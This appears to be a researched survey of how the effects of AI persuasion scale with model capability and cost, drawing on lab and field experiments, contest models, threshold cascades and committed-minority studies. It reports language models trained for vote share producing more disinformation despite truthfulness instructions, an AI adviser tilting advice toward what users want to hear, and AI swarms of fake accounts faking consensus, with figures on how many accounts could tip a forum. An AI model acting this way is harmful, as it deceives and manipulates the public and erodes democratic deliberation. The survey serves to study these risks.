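# How the effects of AI persuasion and manipulation scale with capability and cost

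## What is being scaled, and what a nonlinear effect would look like

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Most recent research concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and can therefore write messages and hold conversations. Political campaigns, charities, companies and fraudsters already pay people to persuade others. A machine that did this work better, or for almost nothing, might change both how much persuasion there is and how well it works.

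The evidence so far seems to show large effects in controlled experiments and small ones in conditions closer to everyday use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models moved opinions further than elite debaters did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued a political point for eight weeks, and attitudes shifted about a tenth as far as they did after one openly persuasive conversation.

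Both results can be right, because they measure different quantities. The debating experiments measure how a persuasive conversation affects a person who sits through it. The result of the eight-week experiment also depends on whether such a conversation takes place. Forecasts of the total effect of better and cheaper models should treat these quantities separately, because they may grow at very different rates.

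### Persuasion, manipulation, capability and cost

Persuasion here means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, mostly by giving reasons they can inspect. Manipulation bypasses people's judgment by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws nearly the same distinction and notes that people easily conflate the two. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly to include deception, hijacking attention and building relationships.

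The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a chatbot can argue from accurate facts while hiding that it was instructed to argue. It is still useful because honest and dishonest influence may not improve at the same pace as models do. An honest persuader can use only the good arguments that exist for a position, while a liar can invent others but may be caught.

Capability and cost are also distinct. Capability is how much a model can change the opinions of someone who engages with it, and cost is the price of each attempt. If only the cost falls, each conversation is as persuasive as before, but there are more of them.

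The price of AI persuasion includes the cost of running the model and the cost of getting people to talk to it, and these can change separately. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a political chatbot. The ads cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68 in total, of which running the model accounted for about five cents. A free model would have lowered the price by only a little over 1%. Most of the money went on recruiting people, so cheaper AI makes persuasion much cheaper only if it also cuts the cost of getting their attention.

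### Receiving a message and accepting it

The standard account of why attention matters comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in the 1991 paper *Information, Values, and Opinion* and the 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller describes opinion change as taking two steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means being exposed to it and taking it in, and then accepts or rejects it. The full theory is called Receive-Accept-Sample, and its last step describes how people draw on what they have accepted when a pollster asks them a question.

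*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) sets out a theory in which political awareness makes people easier to reach but often harder to persuade. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at noticing when a message clashes with their values, and they reject it.

Dobrzynska and Blais then tested the theory on the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on a free trade agreement with the United States. They found support for the first step, as 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, against 30% of the least aware third. But the most aware voters were no more likely than others to bring their opinion into line with their existing leanings, as the second step predicts. Dobrzynska and Blais concede that this is only one election, but the result is a reason to rely on the division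 into two steps more than on the theory's more specific predictions about who resists.

Zaller also revised the account in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), where he keeps the core model but criticises his original book for understating the role of opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape. He also discusses Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions when a pollster asks, but give those positions little weight when they vote. A shift in survey answers may therefore overstate the shift in behaviour.

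Chen and colleagues applied the two steps to LLMs, arguing that earlier studies had measured acceptance and assumed reception. In one of their own trials, reception was rare. They offered $1 to anyone who would talk to the chatbot, and 8,253 people saw the advertisement. It produced 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, or fewer than one per hundred viewers.

### Adding up the total

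Two further quantities complete the account. Opinions drift back after a conversation ends, so only part of the effect lasts. And other people are persuading in the opposite direction. This gives a simple piece of accounting:

**total shift = (reach × effect per exposure × share that persists) − opposing persuasion**

Reach is the share of a population that receives the message. Effect per exposure is the average change among those who receive it, compared with a control group. In this section, the effect is given in percentage points (pp) unless otherwise noted. One point means one person in a hundred changing their answer.

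Suppose a campaign reaches 5% of voters and moves them by an average of 10 pp, the same effect as in the laboratory, and that 15% of this movement lasts until they vote. With no opposition, the total shift is 0.05 × 10 × 0.15 = 0.075 pp, or 75 people in every 100,000, which is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

The numbers are illustrative, and the retention figure is toward the low end of what Chen and colleagues found. In their first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 percentage points higher some five weeks later, so roughly 38% of the effect remained. When the effect was measured in scale points on an average of three related questions, 57% remained. Retention depends on the persuasion, the measure and the time elapsed.

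Because the three factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight, from 0.075 to 0.6 percentage points. If the factors improve together, the total can grow much faster than any one of them, even if there is no threshold at which people suddenly become easier to persuade and the AI has no special persuasive power.

Growth with the cube of the inputs must also eventually slow as those inputs approach their limits. In the example, reach can rise at most twentyfold and retention less than sevenfold, because neither can exceed 100%.

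The formula makes two simplifications that matter later. It treats reach and effect as independent, but the people a campaign reaches may differ from the people in an experiment. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and concluded that paid survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through the Meta advertisements. The formula also simply subtracts opposing persuasion. If two rivals use equally good models on equal audiences, their efforts cancel, but hearing both sides can also reduce the effect of each exposure.

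### Four shapes of growth

A dose–response curve shows how an effect changes as the amount of persuasion or the capability behind it increases. The input might be conversations, dollars or the computing power used to train a model. Four shapes cover most claims about AI persuasion. The figures below are invented.

On a **linear** curve every unit of input adds the same amount, here 0.01 pp.

| Input (units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
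|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (pp) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

With **logarithmic** returns every tenfold increase in input adds the same amount, here 2 pp.

| Input (units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (pp) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Under logarithmic returns, going from 100 units of input to 1,000 produces the same gain as going from 1 to 10, but takes a hundred times as much extra input. This is what people usually mean by diminishing returns. The effect can still grow steadily over time if the input grows exponentially. For example, if each tenfold increase in input adds 2 percentage points and the input grows tenfold every two years, the effect grows by an average of 1 percentage point a year.

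An **S-shaped** curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The figures here come from the formula 10x² ÷ (x² + 2,500), where x is the input.

| Input (units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (pp) | 0.004 | 0.4 | 8 | 9.98 |

At the low end, ten times the input gives almost a hundred times the effect. At the high end it gives next to nothing.

On a **threshold** curve the effect barely responds until the input reaches a critical level, here 300 units, and then jumps.

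| Input (units) | 1 | 10 | 299 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (pp) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

Abrupt change in individuals is neither necessary nor sufficient for abrupt change in a population. If every voter switches suddenly, but each after a different number of arguments, the share who have switched rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as voters hear more arguments. Feedback can make a population change abruptly even if no individual has a threshold, for example when people who change their minds go on to persuade others.

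### Small shifts and close votes

Majority voting adds its own discontinuity, because a gradual shift in opinion changes the law only when it crosses the 50% threshold. If a proposal is losing a referendum of a million voters by 499,600 to 500,400 and 300 people switch from no to yes, it still loses, by 200 votes. If 750 people switch, which is the 0.075 pp of the earlier example, it passes by 700.

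This is why researchers who find tiny effects hesitate to call them harmless. The political scientist Alexander Coppock said in a Yale University press release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that small advertising effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election".

The argument is sound for a single close vote but weaker as a claim about politics in general. Suppose the margins of many referendums are spread evenly between a 10-point loss and a 10-point win. A shift of 0.075 pp moves each margin by 0.15 points, because every switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, and this changes the result in 0.75% of the referendums. Doubling the shift doubles that percentage. The outcome of a single referendum changes abruptly once the shift is large enough, but across many referendums the number of changed results grows in proportion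 to the shift in opinion.

### The level before AI

Political advertising has small effects, so any persuasive effect LLMs add starts from a low base. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a representative sample either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial, then asked about the candidates. Across 49 advertisements, the average effect on a candidate's favourability was 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

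Coppock and colleagues designed the experiments to test a common explanation for small averages like these, that they conceal large effects on particular people or from particular advertisements. They found little sign of it. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded much alike. A later correction note, *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, gives the largest positive weekly estimate as 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average, but samples of one or two thousand can produce estimates that large by chance.

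These results measure only the effect per exposure, since everyone in the treatment groups was shown an advertisement and surveyed immediately afterwards. Even so, the standard error on the pooled voting result was 0.7 pp. At an input of 10 units, the linear, S-shaped and threshold curves above predict effects of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 pp, so 34,000 people would not be enough to tell them apart with a standard error that large.

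Field experiments on real campaigns give an even lower figure. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in a general election is zero. Pooling the existing studies of contact within two months of election day, they estimated that it persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

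Kalla and Broockman attribute this to most voters having already heard, by the autumn, the arguments they care to remember, with the party label on the ballot deciding the rest of their choice. Poor reach does not explain the result, because where they could, Kalla and Broockman counted the effect only on people the campaign had contacted. Opponents were not cancelling out the message either, since a rival campaign could not know which voters were in the treatment group.

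The same research shows that the effect depends heavily on the setting. In ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, campaign contact moved votes by about 3 percentage points, about 25 times the general-election figure. Contact long before a general election also often had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had decayed in the two studies that measured it again later.

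### Two expectations

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and warned of "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Fox News, 2023). In a 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

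Others expect attention and prior commitments to keep the total effect small however good the models get. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part; getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the experiments as persuasion in easy mode. Participants have volunteered their attention for a long, dense conversation, probably do not hold the belief very strongly, and trust the chatbot as a source by default.

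These positions conflict less than they appear to. Altman's prediction is about capability, and so mainly about effect per exposure. The sceptics argue mostly about reach, and about how much of the effect measured in the laboratory persists outside it. A model could be more persuasive than any human and still have little total effect if few people talked to it.

They do disagree about whether capability can also increase the other factors. If persuasion covers only what happens once a conversation has begun, a better model doesn't reach more people. In the illustrative example, doubling its effect from 10 to 20 pp while reach stays at 5% brings the total to just 0.15 pp. But if winning attention and building relationships are skills that improve with the model, as Linch's wider definition allows, then reach and persistence could rise along with the effect, and the total would grow as the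 product of all three.

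## Models of persuaders who face falling costs

Reach depends partly on how much persuasion someone is willing to buy, which depends on its price. A campaign will pay to win an issue only if winning is worth more than it costs, so a gradual fall in price can make spending start suddenly. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this decision for a governing elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. The model works the same way whether the elite's motives are good or bad.

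### The price at which an elite acts

In each period the elite wants one of two policies, numbered 0 and 1. The symbols are:

- s is the state of the world, 0 or 1. The elite wants the policy with the same number, and learns s at the start of the period.
- π is the probability that s will be 1 in any given period.
- p is the share of the public that supports policy 1. Policy 1 passes if p is above 50% and policy 0 passes if it is below. At exactly 50% the elite can choose.
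- H is the benefit to the elite of getting the policy it wants for one period.
- c(x) is the cost of moving p by x in either direction.
- β is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the elite gives to the next period compared with this one.

The cost is convex, so each extra point of opinion costs more than the one before. Kunievsky reasons that changing a few minds is much easier than changing a whole society. The simulations use c(x) = kx², where k sets the overall price, and represent better persuasion technology as a lower k.

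Suppose that in the last period, when the elite has no future to plan for, H = 1, the elite wants policy 1, and 40% of the public supports it. The elite needs to move opinion by 10 points, which costs k × 0.1², or 0.01k. At k = 101 the shift costs 1.01, more than the policy is worth, so the elite does nothing. At k = 99 it costs 0.99, so the elite pays for the whole shift. It never buys a smaller shift, because 45% support gains it nothing, or a larger one, because support beyond 50% costs more and gains nothing extra. A 2% fall in price therefore moves opinion by 10 points.

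In general, the elite will pay for a shift of x as long as the cost, kx², is less than H, so the largest worthwhile shift is √(H/k). If k falls to a quarter of its value, that shift only doubles. The table shows this for H = 1. Its last column matters once the elite has a rival.

| Price level k | Cost of a 10-point shift | Largest worthwhile shift | Majority a rival cannot afford to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
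| 400 | 4.00 | 5 points | 55% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10 points | 60% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 50 points | 100% |

The elite responds to falling costs abruptly on any one issue but gradually across many. If it faces many issues on which its shortfall from a majority is spread evenly between 0 and 50 points, it can afford to win 20% of them at k = 100 and 40% at k = 25.

An elite with another period ahead acts sooner as costs fall. With β = 0.9 and π = 0.5, it buys the 10-point shift once the price falls to k = 145 instead of k = 100, because an evenly split public will also let it choose either policy next period at no further cost. At k = 145, an elite that already has the policy it wants also starts to move opinion, but only from 40% to about 43%, which makes a later push cheaper. Partial shifts can therefore occur in earlier periods, though in this example they also begin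 abruptly.

### Why a single elite prefers a divided public

If an elite has 90% support for policy 1 and later wants policy 0, it must move opinion by 40 points. An evenly divided public protects the elite in case it changes its mind. Kunievsky proves that, over an indefinite future, a single elite never moves opinion away from 50%, and keeps it there once it reaches that point. When persuasion gets cheaper, each step towards 50% stays the same size or grows.

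This is the "polarization" in the paper's title. The term means only that support for a policy is evenly split, not that the two halves dislike each other or hold extreme views. The elite has a stronger incentive to move opinion toward an even split when it is patient and the stakes are high. The incentive is weaker when the elite has the policy it wants and is fairly sure it will still want it later, because it then has less need for insurance.

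### Two elites that take turns

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that alternates in power with the first and always wants the opposite policy. An evenly divided public is now also a liability, since the next government can reverse the policy for free. The elite in power can prevent this by building a majority so large that overturning it would cost its rival more than H. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions.

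Suppose H = 1, β = 0.9 and π = 0.8, the elite in power wants policy 1, and 55% of people support it. Protecting the policy for another period is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the elite, because there is an 80% chance that it will still want the policy. At k = 100, a secure majority is 60%, which costs 0.25 to reach. At k = 25, it is 70%, which costs 0.56. Both costs are below 0.72, so the elite pays them. Below about k = 9, the cost exceeds 0.72 and the elite doesn't try to change opinion. Below k = 4, a rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support.

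Falling costs can produce larger majorities for a while and then make them pointless. In long-horizon simulations, Kunievsky finds that very cheap persuasion leads back to an even split, because neither elite can defend any other position.

These results assume that opinion stays where an elite puts it until someone pays to move it again. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, roughly half of the effect wore off within about five weeks. If half of a push from 55% to 70% wore off before the rival took office, support would fall to 62.5%, and at k = 25 the rival could afford to reverse it.

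The model also assumes that both elites face the same costs, and the result changes considerably if they don't. An elite with cheaper technology than its rival pays less for each point of opinion. It also needs a smaller majority to be secure, because the rival can afford to reverse less of it. Starting from an even split, the elite must spend H multiplied by the ratio of its own k to its rival's. With equal costs, a secure majority always costs H, however cheap persuasion becomes, and the elite in the example would not buy one. If its costs were a quarter of its rival's, it would pay only 0.25H and would buy the majority. The rival would have to pay 4H for one.

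### When both sides persuade at once

In Kunievsky's model, only the elite in power can persuade, but rival campaigns usually spend at the same time on the same audience. Economists model this competition as a contest. The first example in Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, has two parties that buy amounts G₁ and G₂ of advertising. The first party's chance of winning is G₁ ÷ (G₁ + G₂).

Each party buys advertising until another dollar of it would raise its expected winnings by less than a dollar. If office is worth V to each of the two parties and a unit of advertising costs c, each buys V ÷ (4c) units. When the cost falls to a tenth, each party still spends V ÷ 4 and still has a 50% chance of winning, but voters see ten times as many messages.

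*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) allows the two sides to have different costs. If one side pays *a* per unit of effort and its rival pays *b*, the first side wins with probability bʳ ÷ (aʳ + bʳ). The exponent r measures how strongly relative effort affects the outcome. Both sides spend the same amount, so the one with the lower cost gets more effort for its money. The probability depends only on the ratio of the costs, so it doesn't change if both fall tenfold.

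| Cost advantage | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times cheaper | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| 10 times cheaper | 56% | 76% | 91% |
| 100 times cheaper | 61% | 91% | 99% |

Unequal access to cheap AI could decide a contest in which effort matters a lot, but would barely affect one in which it doesn't. Effort probably matters less in general elections between well-known parties, where Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on votes. It may matter more in ballot measures, where contact had much larger effects.

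Both sides also spend less when a contest is lopsided. With r = 1, two equal sides each spend 25% of the prize's value, but if one has a tenfold cost advantage, each spends only about 8%. Low spending may therefore mean that one side has little chance of winning.

### Whether equal access cancels out

The cancellation depends on the formula for the chance of winning. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives two such formulas from the way an audience weighs evidence. One is the ratio used above, and the other depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts.

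If one side sends 12 messages per voter and the other sends 10, the ratio formula gives the first side a 12 ÷ 22, or 55%, chance of winning. The difference formula gives it 52%, if each extra message adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. If AI then multiplies both sides' messages by ten, the ratio formula still gives 55%, but the difference formula gives 70%, because the gap has grown from 2 messages to 20. Under the difference formula, AI that is equally cheap for both sides would therefore magnify any advantage in money that one side already had.

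The ratio formula suits an audience with scarce attention, where each new message displaces another, while the difference formula suits an audience that takes in every message and adds them up. The ratio seems the better guess for mass campaigns, because ten times as many political messages would exceed what most voters are willing to read. It is less obviously right for a small audience that has to listen, such as a court or a committee.

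Skaperdas and Vaidya also describe a limiting case in which both sides know exactly what the audience believed beforehand. The side that spends more then wins with certainty, because it can work out how much evidence it needs. An AI system that predicted voters' opinions very well could therefore make a small lead in spending much more decisive, without being any more persuasive.

Equal effort need not give persuaders equal chances either, since the truth and the audience's existing biases also matter. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder studied a 2007 reform in Mexico that equalised access to broadcast advertising slots. They compared neighbouring precincts that received different mixes of party advertisements because broadcast signals crossed state borders. Advertisements on AM radio raised the vote shares of two parties, the PAN and the PRD, but not that of the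 PRI, which had long dominated Mexican politics. They attribute this to voters knowing less about the PAN and the PRD, and so having more to learn from their advertisements. If cheap AI were available to everyone, it might likewise help little-known candidates more than famous ones.

Evidence from US television advertising fits the idea that the imbalance between competitors is what matters. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared neighbouring counties that received different amounts of advertising in the presidential campaigns of 2004 to 2012. Total advertising had almost no effect on turnout. But Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that when the gap between the two parties' advertising grew by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the gap between the parties' vote shares grew by about 0.5 percentage points. Their results also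 suggest that advertising worked by changing which party's supporters voted, so a contest model can describe the outcome correctly even if nobody changed their mind.

### Unequal access

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that having the strongest AI could come to matter more than having the better case or more skilled advocates. In the contest model, better AI is equivalent to a cost advantage, because an AI that is twice as persuasive per conversation halves the cost of a given effect.

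The side with higher costs may also give up. In *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2010) model two parties that pay to inform a voter and can stop at any time. The party with lower costs provides more information, and its opponent provides less. The voter can benefit if the lower-cost party's costs rise, because voters learn most when they hear from both sides. This is an argument against unequal access to AI persuasion tools, even when the side with better access is honest.

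Small advantages add up when the prize goes to whoever wins a majority of many separate contests, such as seats in a legislature. A party with a 55% chance in each of 101 independent districts wins a majority of them about 84% of the time. Its majority is less certain in real elections, because a national swing affects every district. Fan and colleagues show that under majority rule a sufficiently weak side would do better to withdraw than to maintain its spending. Its opponent could then cut back too, so the two sides never settle on fixed levels of spending.

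So far, American campaigns do not seem to have very unequal access to AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) found that Republicans' use of AI-generated content was 5.3% higher than Democrats', in relative terms. Moving from the 25th percentile of campaign funding (about $20,000) to the 75th (about $238,000) was associated with only a 3.8% increase in use. Incumbents used about 20% less than challengers, the largest of these gaps. These figures cover how often campaigns used AI, and campaigns that use it equally often may still have models of very different quality.

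In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult. They expect AI to matter most for actors with few resources, because it relaxes the limits on how much they can produce. If they are right, cheap AI may reduce some inequalities between campaigns. They also point to state control over AI development, which could build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology, where no rival campaign can offset them by buying more messages.

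### Models with other kinds of competition

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) departs from the simple contest by comparing a challenger who must send every voter the same message with one who knows voters' preferences and can send different groups private messages. It identifies which elections are unwinnable for each, meaning that the challenger has no chance in any equilibrium. If an election is unwinnable only with public messages, gaining the means to target voters makes victory possible. This threshold depends on access to information about voters, not on the cost of a message.

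Campaigns with cheap messages may also leave many voters out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents an illustrative model of a campaign that divides a fixed number of contacts among 543 constituencies. Contact produces data that improves the campaign's predictions, which leads it to direct more contact to the same places. Over several elections, the campaign keeps talking to some voters and gives up on the rest. The model includes only one campaign, and a rival might find the neglected voters worth approaching.

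In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for votes in a simulated election. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. If both sides trained their models this way, the extra disinformation would remain even if their vote gains cancelled out. The audience was simulated, so the effect sizes may not carry over to people.

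Competition between persuaders looks better for the audience when its members can choose whom to listen to. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user takes advice from several AI systems with their own aims. The user does well in equilibrium if the market as a whole is close enough to the user's interests, even if no single adviser is. Advisers gain by being chosen, so they have a reason to be useful. A voter who receives unrequested messages from two campaigns can't create this incentive, because the voter doesn't choose which campaign to hear from.

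Influence can also arise without anyone paying for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate this tilt treat agreement as information, and their factual beliefs shift towards their politics. Users who understand the tilt can correct for it because it is predictable, but they still learn less. Since there is no campaign budget, falling costs matter here only by increasing the number of people who ask for advice.

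### Limits on attention and scale

In Kunievsky's model, an elite can move opinion to any level if it pays enough. Chen and colleagues point out that chatbot persuasion requires people to agree to talk, which limits how far spending can shift opinion. If only 30% of voters would ever talk to a chatbot, and the conversation moved them by 10 percentage points on average, the largest possible shift across all voters would be 3 points. An elite that needed a 10-point shift could not get it at any price, so falling costs would never reach the threshold.

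The effect of a fall in price also depends on the assumption that cost is quadratic. If cost rose with the fourth power of the shift, cutting the price to a quarter would increase the largest worthwhile shift by 41% instead of doubling it. If cost rose in proportion to the shift, the same cut would quadruple it. Kunievsky chose the quadratic form for the simulations and did not estimate it from data, so the model cannot be used to estimate how close any real campaign is to its threshold.

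Cheaper AI also lowers k by a smaller proportion than the price of AI falls, because Chen and colleagues spent nearly all their money on recruiting people. At their prices, free AI would lower a k of 120 only to about 118, still well above the 100 at which the elite in the last-period example acts.

Attention may even become harder to get. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) describes how content quality and audience selectivity affect each other. The outcome falls into three regimes, and the boundary depends on how much effort attention takes. Generative AI could raise that effort by adding to the material people have to sort through. Each persuader would then have lower production costs but face more competition for attention, partly from other persuaders.

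*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that, in practice, some messages have more impact than others mainly because they reach more people. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. A contest between AI-equipped campaigns may therefore depend more on who controls a large audience than on who has the better model.

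### Predictions that could be observed

If Kunievsky's threshold is real, groups that pay for persuasion should start with issues on which they are just short of a majority and move to larger gaps as costs fall. Polls taken before each campaign would show this pattern. Campaigns already prefer close contests, so the evidence for the threshold would have to be that the gaps widen over time. They should widen roughly with the square root of the fall in cost if the model's quadratic cost function is right.

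The prediction about division is harder to test. If one elite stays in power, support for its policies should drift towards 50%, even on questions where the public used to agree. If two elites alternate, support could move in either direction depending on the cost of persuasion, k, so almost any result would fit the model unless someone had measured that cost separately.

The contest models make more specific predictions because they cover spending and the number of messages as well as opinion. If both sides gain equally cheap AI, the number of messages should rise about as fast as their cost falls, with little change in spending or vote margins. If only one side gains it, that side should win more often while both spend less. If two campaigns send more messages but keep the same ratio between them, a widening vote margin would be evidence for the difference formula, under which the effects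 of equal access do not cancel out.

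## Models of how persuasion spreads and how audiences adapt

In the contest models, a campaign changes opinions only by sending messages. But people influence one another, so each person a campaign convinces may convince others at no extra cost. Persuasion can also make people suspicious, which makes the next message less effective. Whether a small shift in opinion grows or fades depends on which of these effects is stronger.

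### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

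If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

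Under the same rule, adding fake participants could have little effect until one more has a very large effect. Suppose thresholds average 25 with a standard deviation of 10. Without interference, about one of the hundred people joins. Three fake rioters raise the number of real rioters to about three, and a fourth brings in almost everybody. Measuring the effect of the first three would have given no reason to expect this jump.

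Such cascades are also fragile. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, more than half will produce at most one rioter, because somebody with a very low threshold is missing. When he models friends as more influential than strangers, the original crowd of 100 most often produces a single rioter. A persuader trying to start a cascade would need to know people's thresholds in detail, and opinion polls do not measure them.

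### Simple and complex contagion

An idea spreads by simple contagion if hearing it from one person can be enough, as with most news. Let x(t) be the number of people convinced in round t, and let R be the average number of others that each of them goes on to convince. Then:

**x(t + 1) = R × x(t)**

If each convert persuades an average of R others, an R of 0.5 means that 100 converts produce 50 more, then 25, and the total approaches 200. For any R below 1, the final total is the original number multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − R), so an R of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If R is 1, every round adds the same number. Each round is larger than the last only if R is above 1, and even then growth slows as the people still open to persuasion run out.

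The same equation describes any feedback loop if x is the amount of influence in one round and R is the amount that each unit of it causes in the next. A loop can therefore add a lot of influence without growing indefinitely. The campaign in the earlier example shifted opinion by 0.075 percentage points. A loop with R = 0.5 would raise the total to 0.15 points, and one with R = 0.9 would raise it to 0.75. Granovetter's first crowd has an R of exactly 1, since each rioter brings in one more, which is why a single gap in the thresholds stops the riot.

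In complex contagion, people need to hear an idea from several others before they adopt it. Granovetter gives the example of a rumour that some people will not believe or repeat until they have heard it more than once. This makes the number of apparent sources much more important. Suppose each account in a campaign has a 1% chance of reaching a given person:

| Accounts | Chance of hearing from at least one | Chance of hearing from at least two |
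|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

With ten times as many accounts, a person is 6.6 times as likely to hear from at least one and 62 times as likely to hear from at least two. Cheap artificial accounts should therefore most affect the spread of ideas that people adopt only after hearing them from several sources, as long as people believe the accounts belong to different humans.

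### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested for a threshold of this kind with real people. They recruited 194 participants online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

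The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of members, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In groups with 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

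Centola and colleagues do not expect the tipping point to always be 25%. In their model, it is lower when people remember fewer past interactions and slightly higher when people are attached to the existing convention. They estimated from the participants' choices that memory spanned roughly 9 to 13 interactions.

Because pairing was random, confederates who made up 25% of a group also took part in about 25% of other people's conversations. If tipping depends on that share of conversations, tipping a forum of 30,000 people would take 10,000 fake accounts as active as ordinary members, or 1,000 accounts ten times as active. Running those accounts would be a large operation for human staff, but much less work with software.

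The experiment is a better guide to public conventions than to votes. It paid participants to agree with whoever they met next, so switching became profitable once enough others had switched. A voter gains nothing by voting the same way as a neighbour, and the ballot is secret. A committed minority might more easily change what people feel able to say on a forum than what they privately think.

### Artificial majorities

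*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI could supply such minorities. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these agents.

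The agents would join many different communities, express the same view in each community's own style, and like one another's posts. This would look to readers like agreement among unconnected people. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to follow these apparent norms more than the evidence, and some would then repeat the view themselves, persuading others without the agents' involvement.

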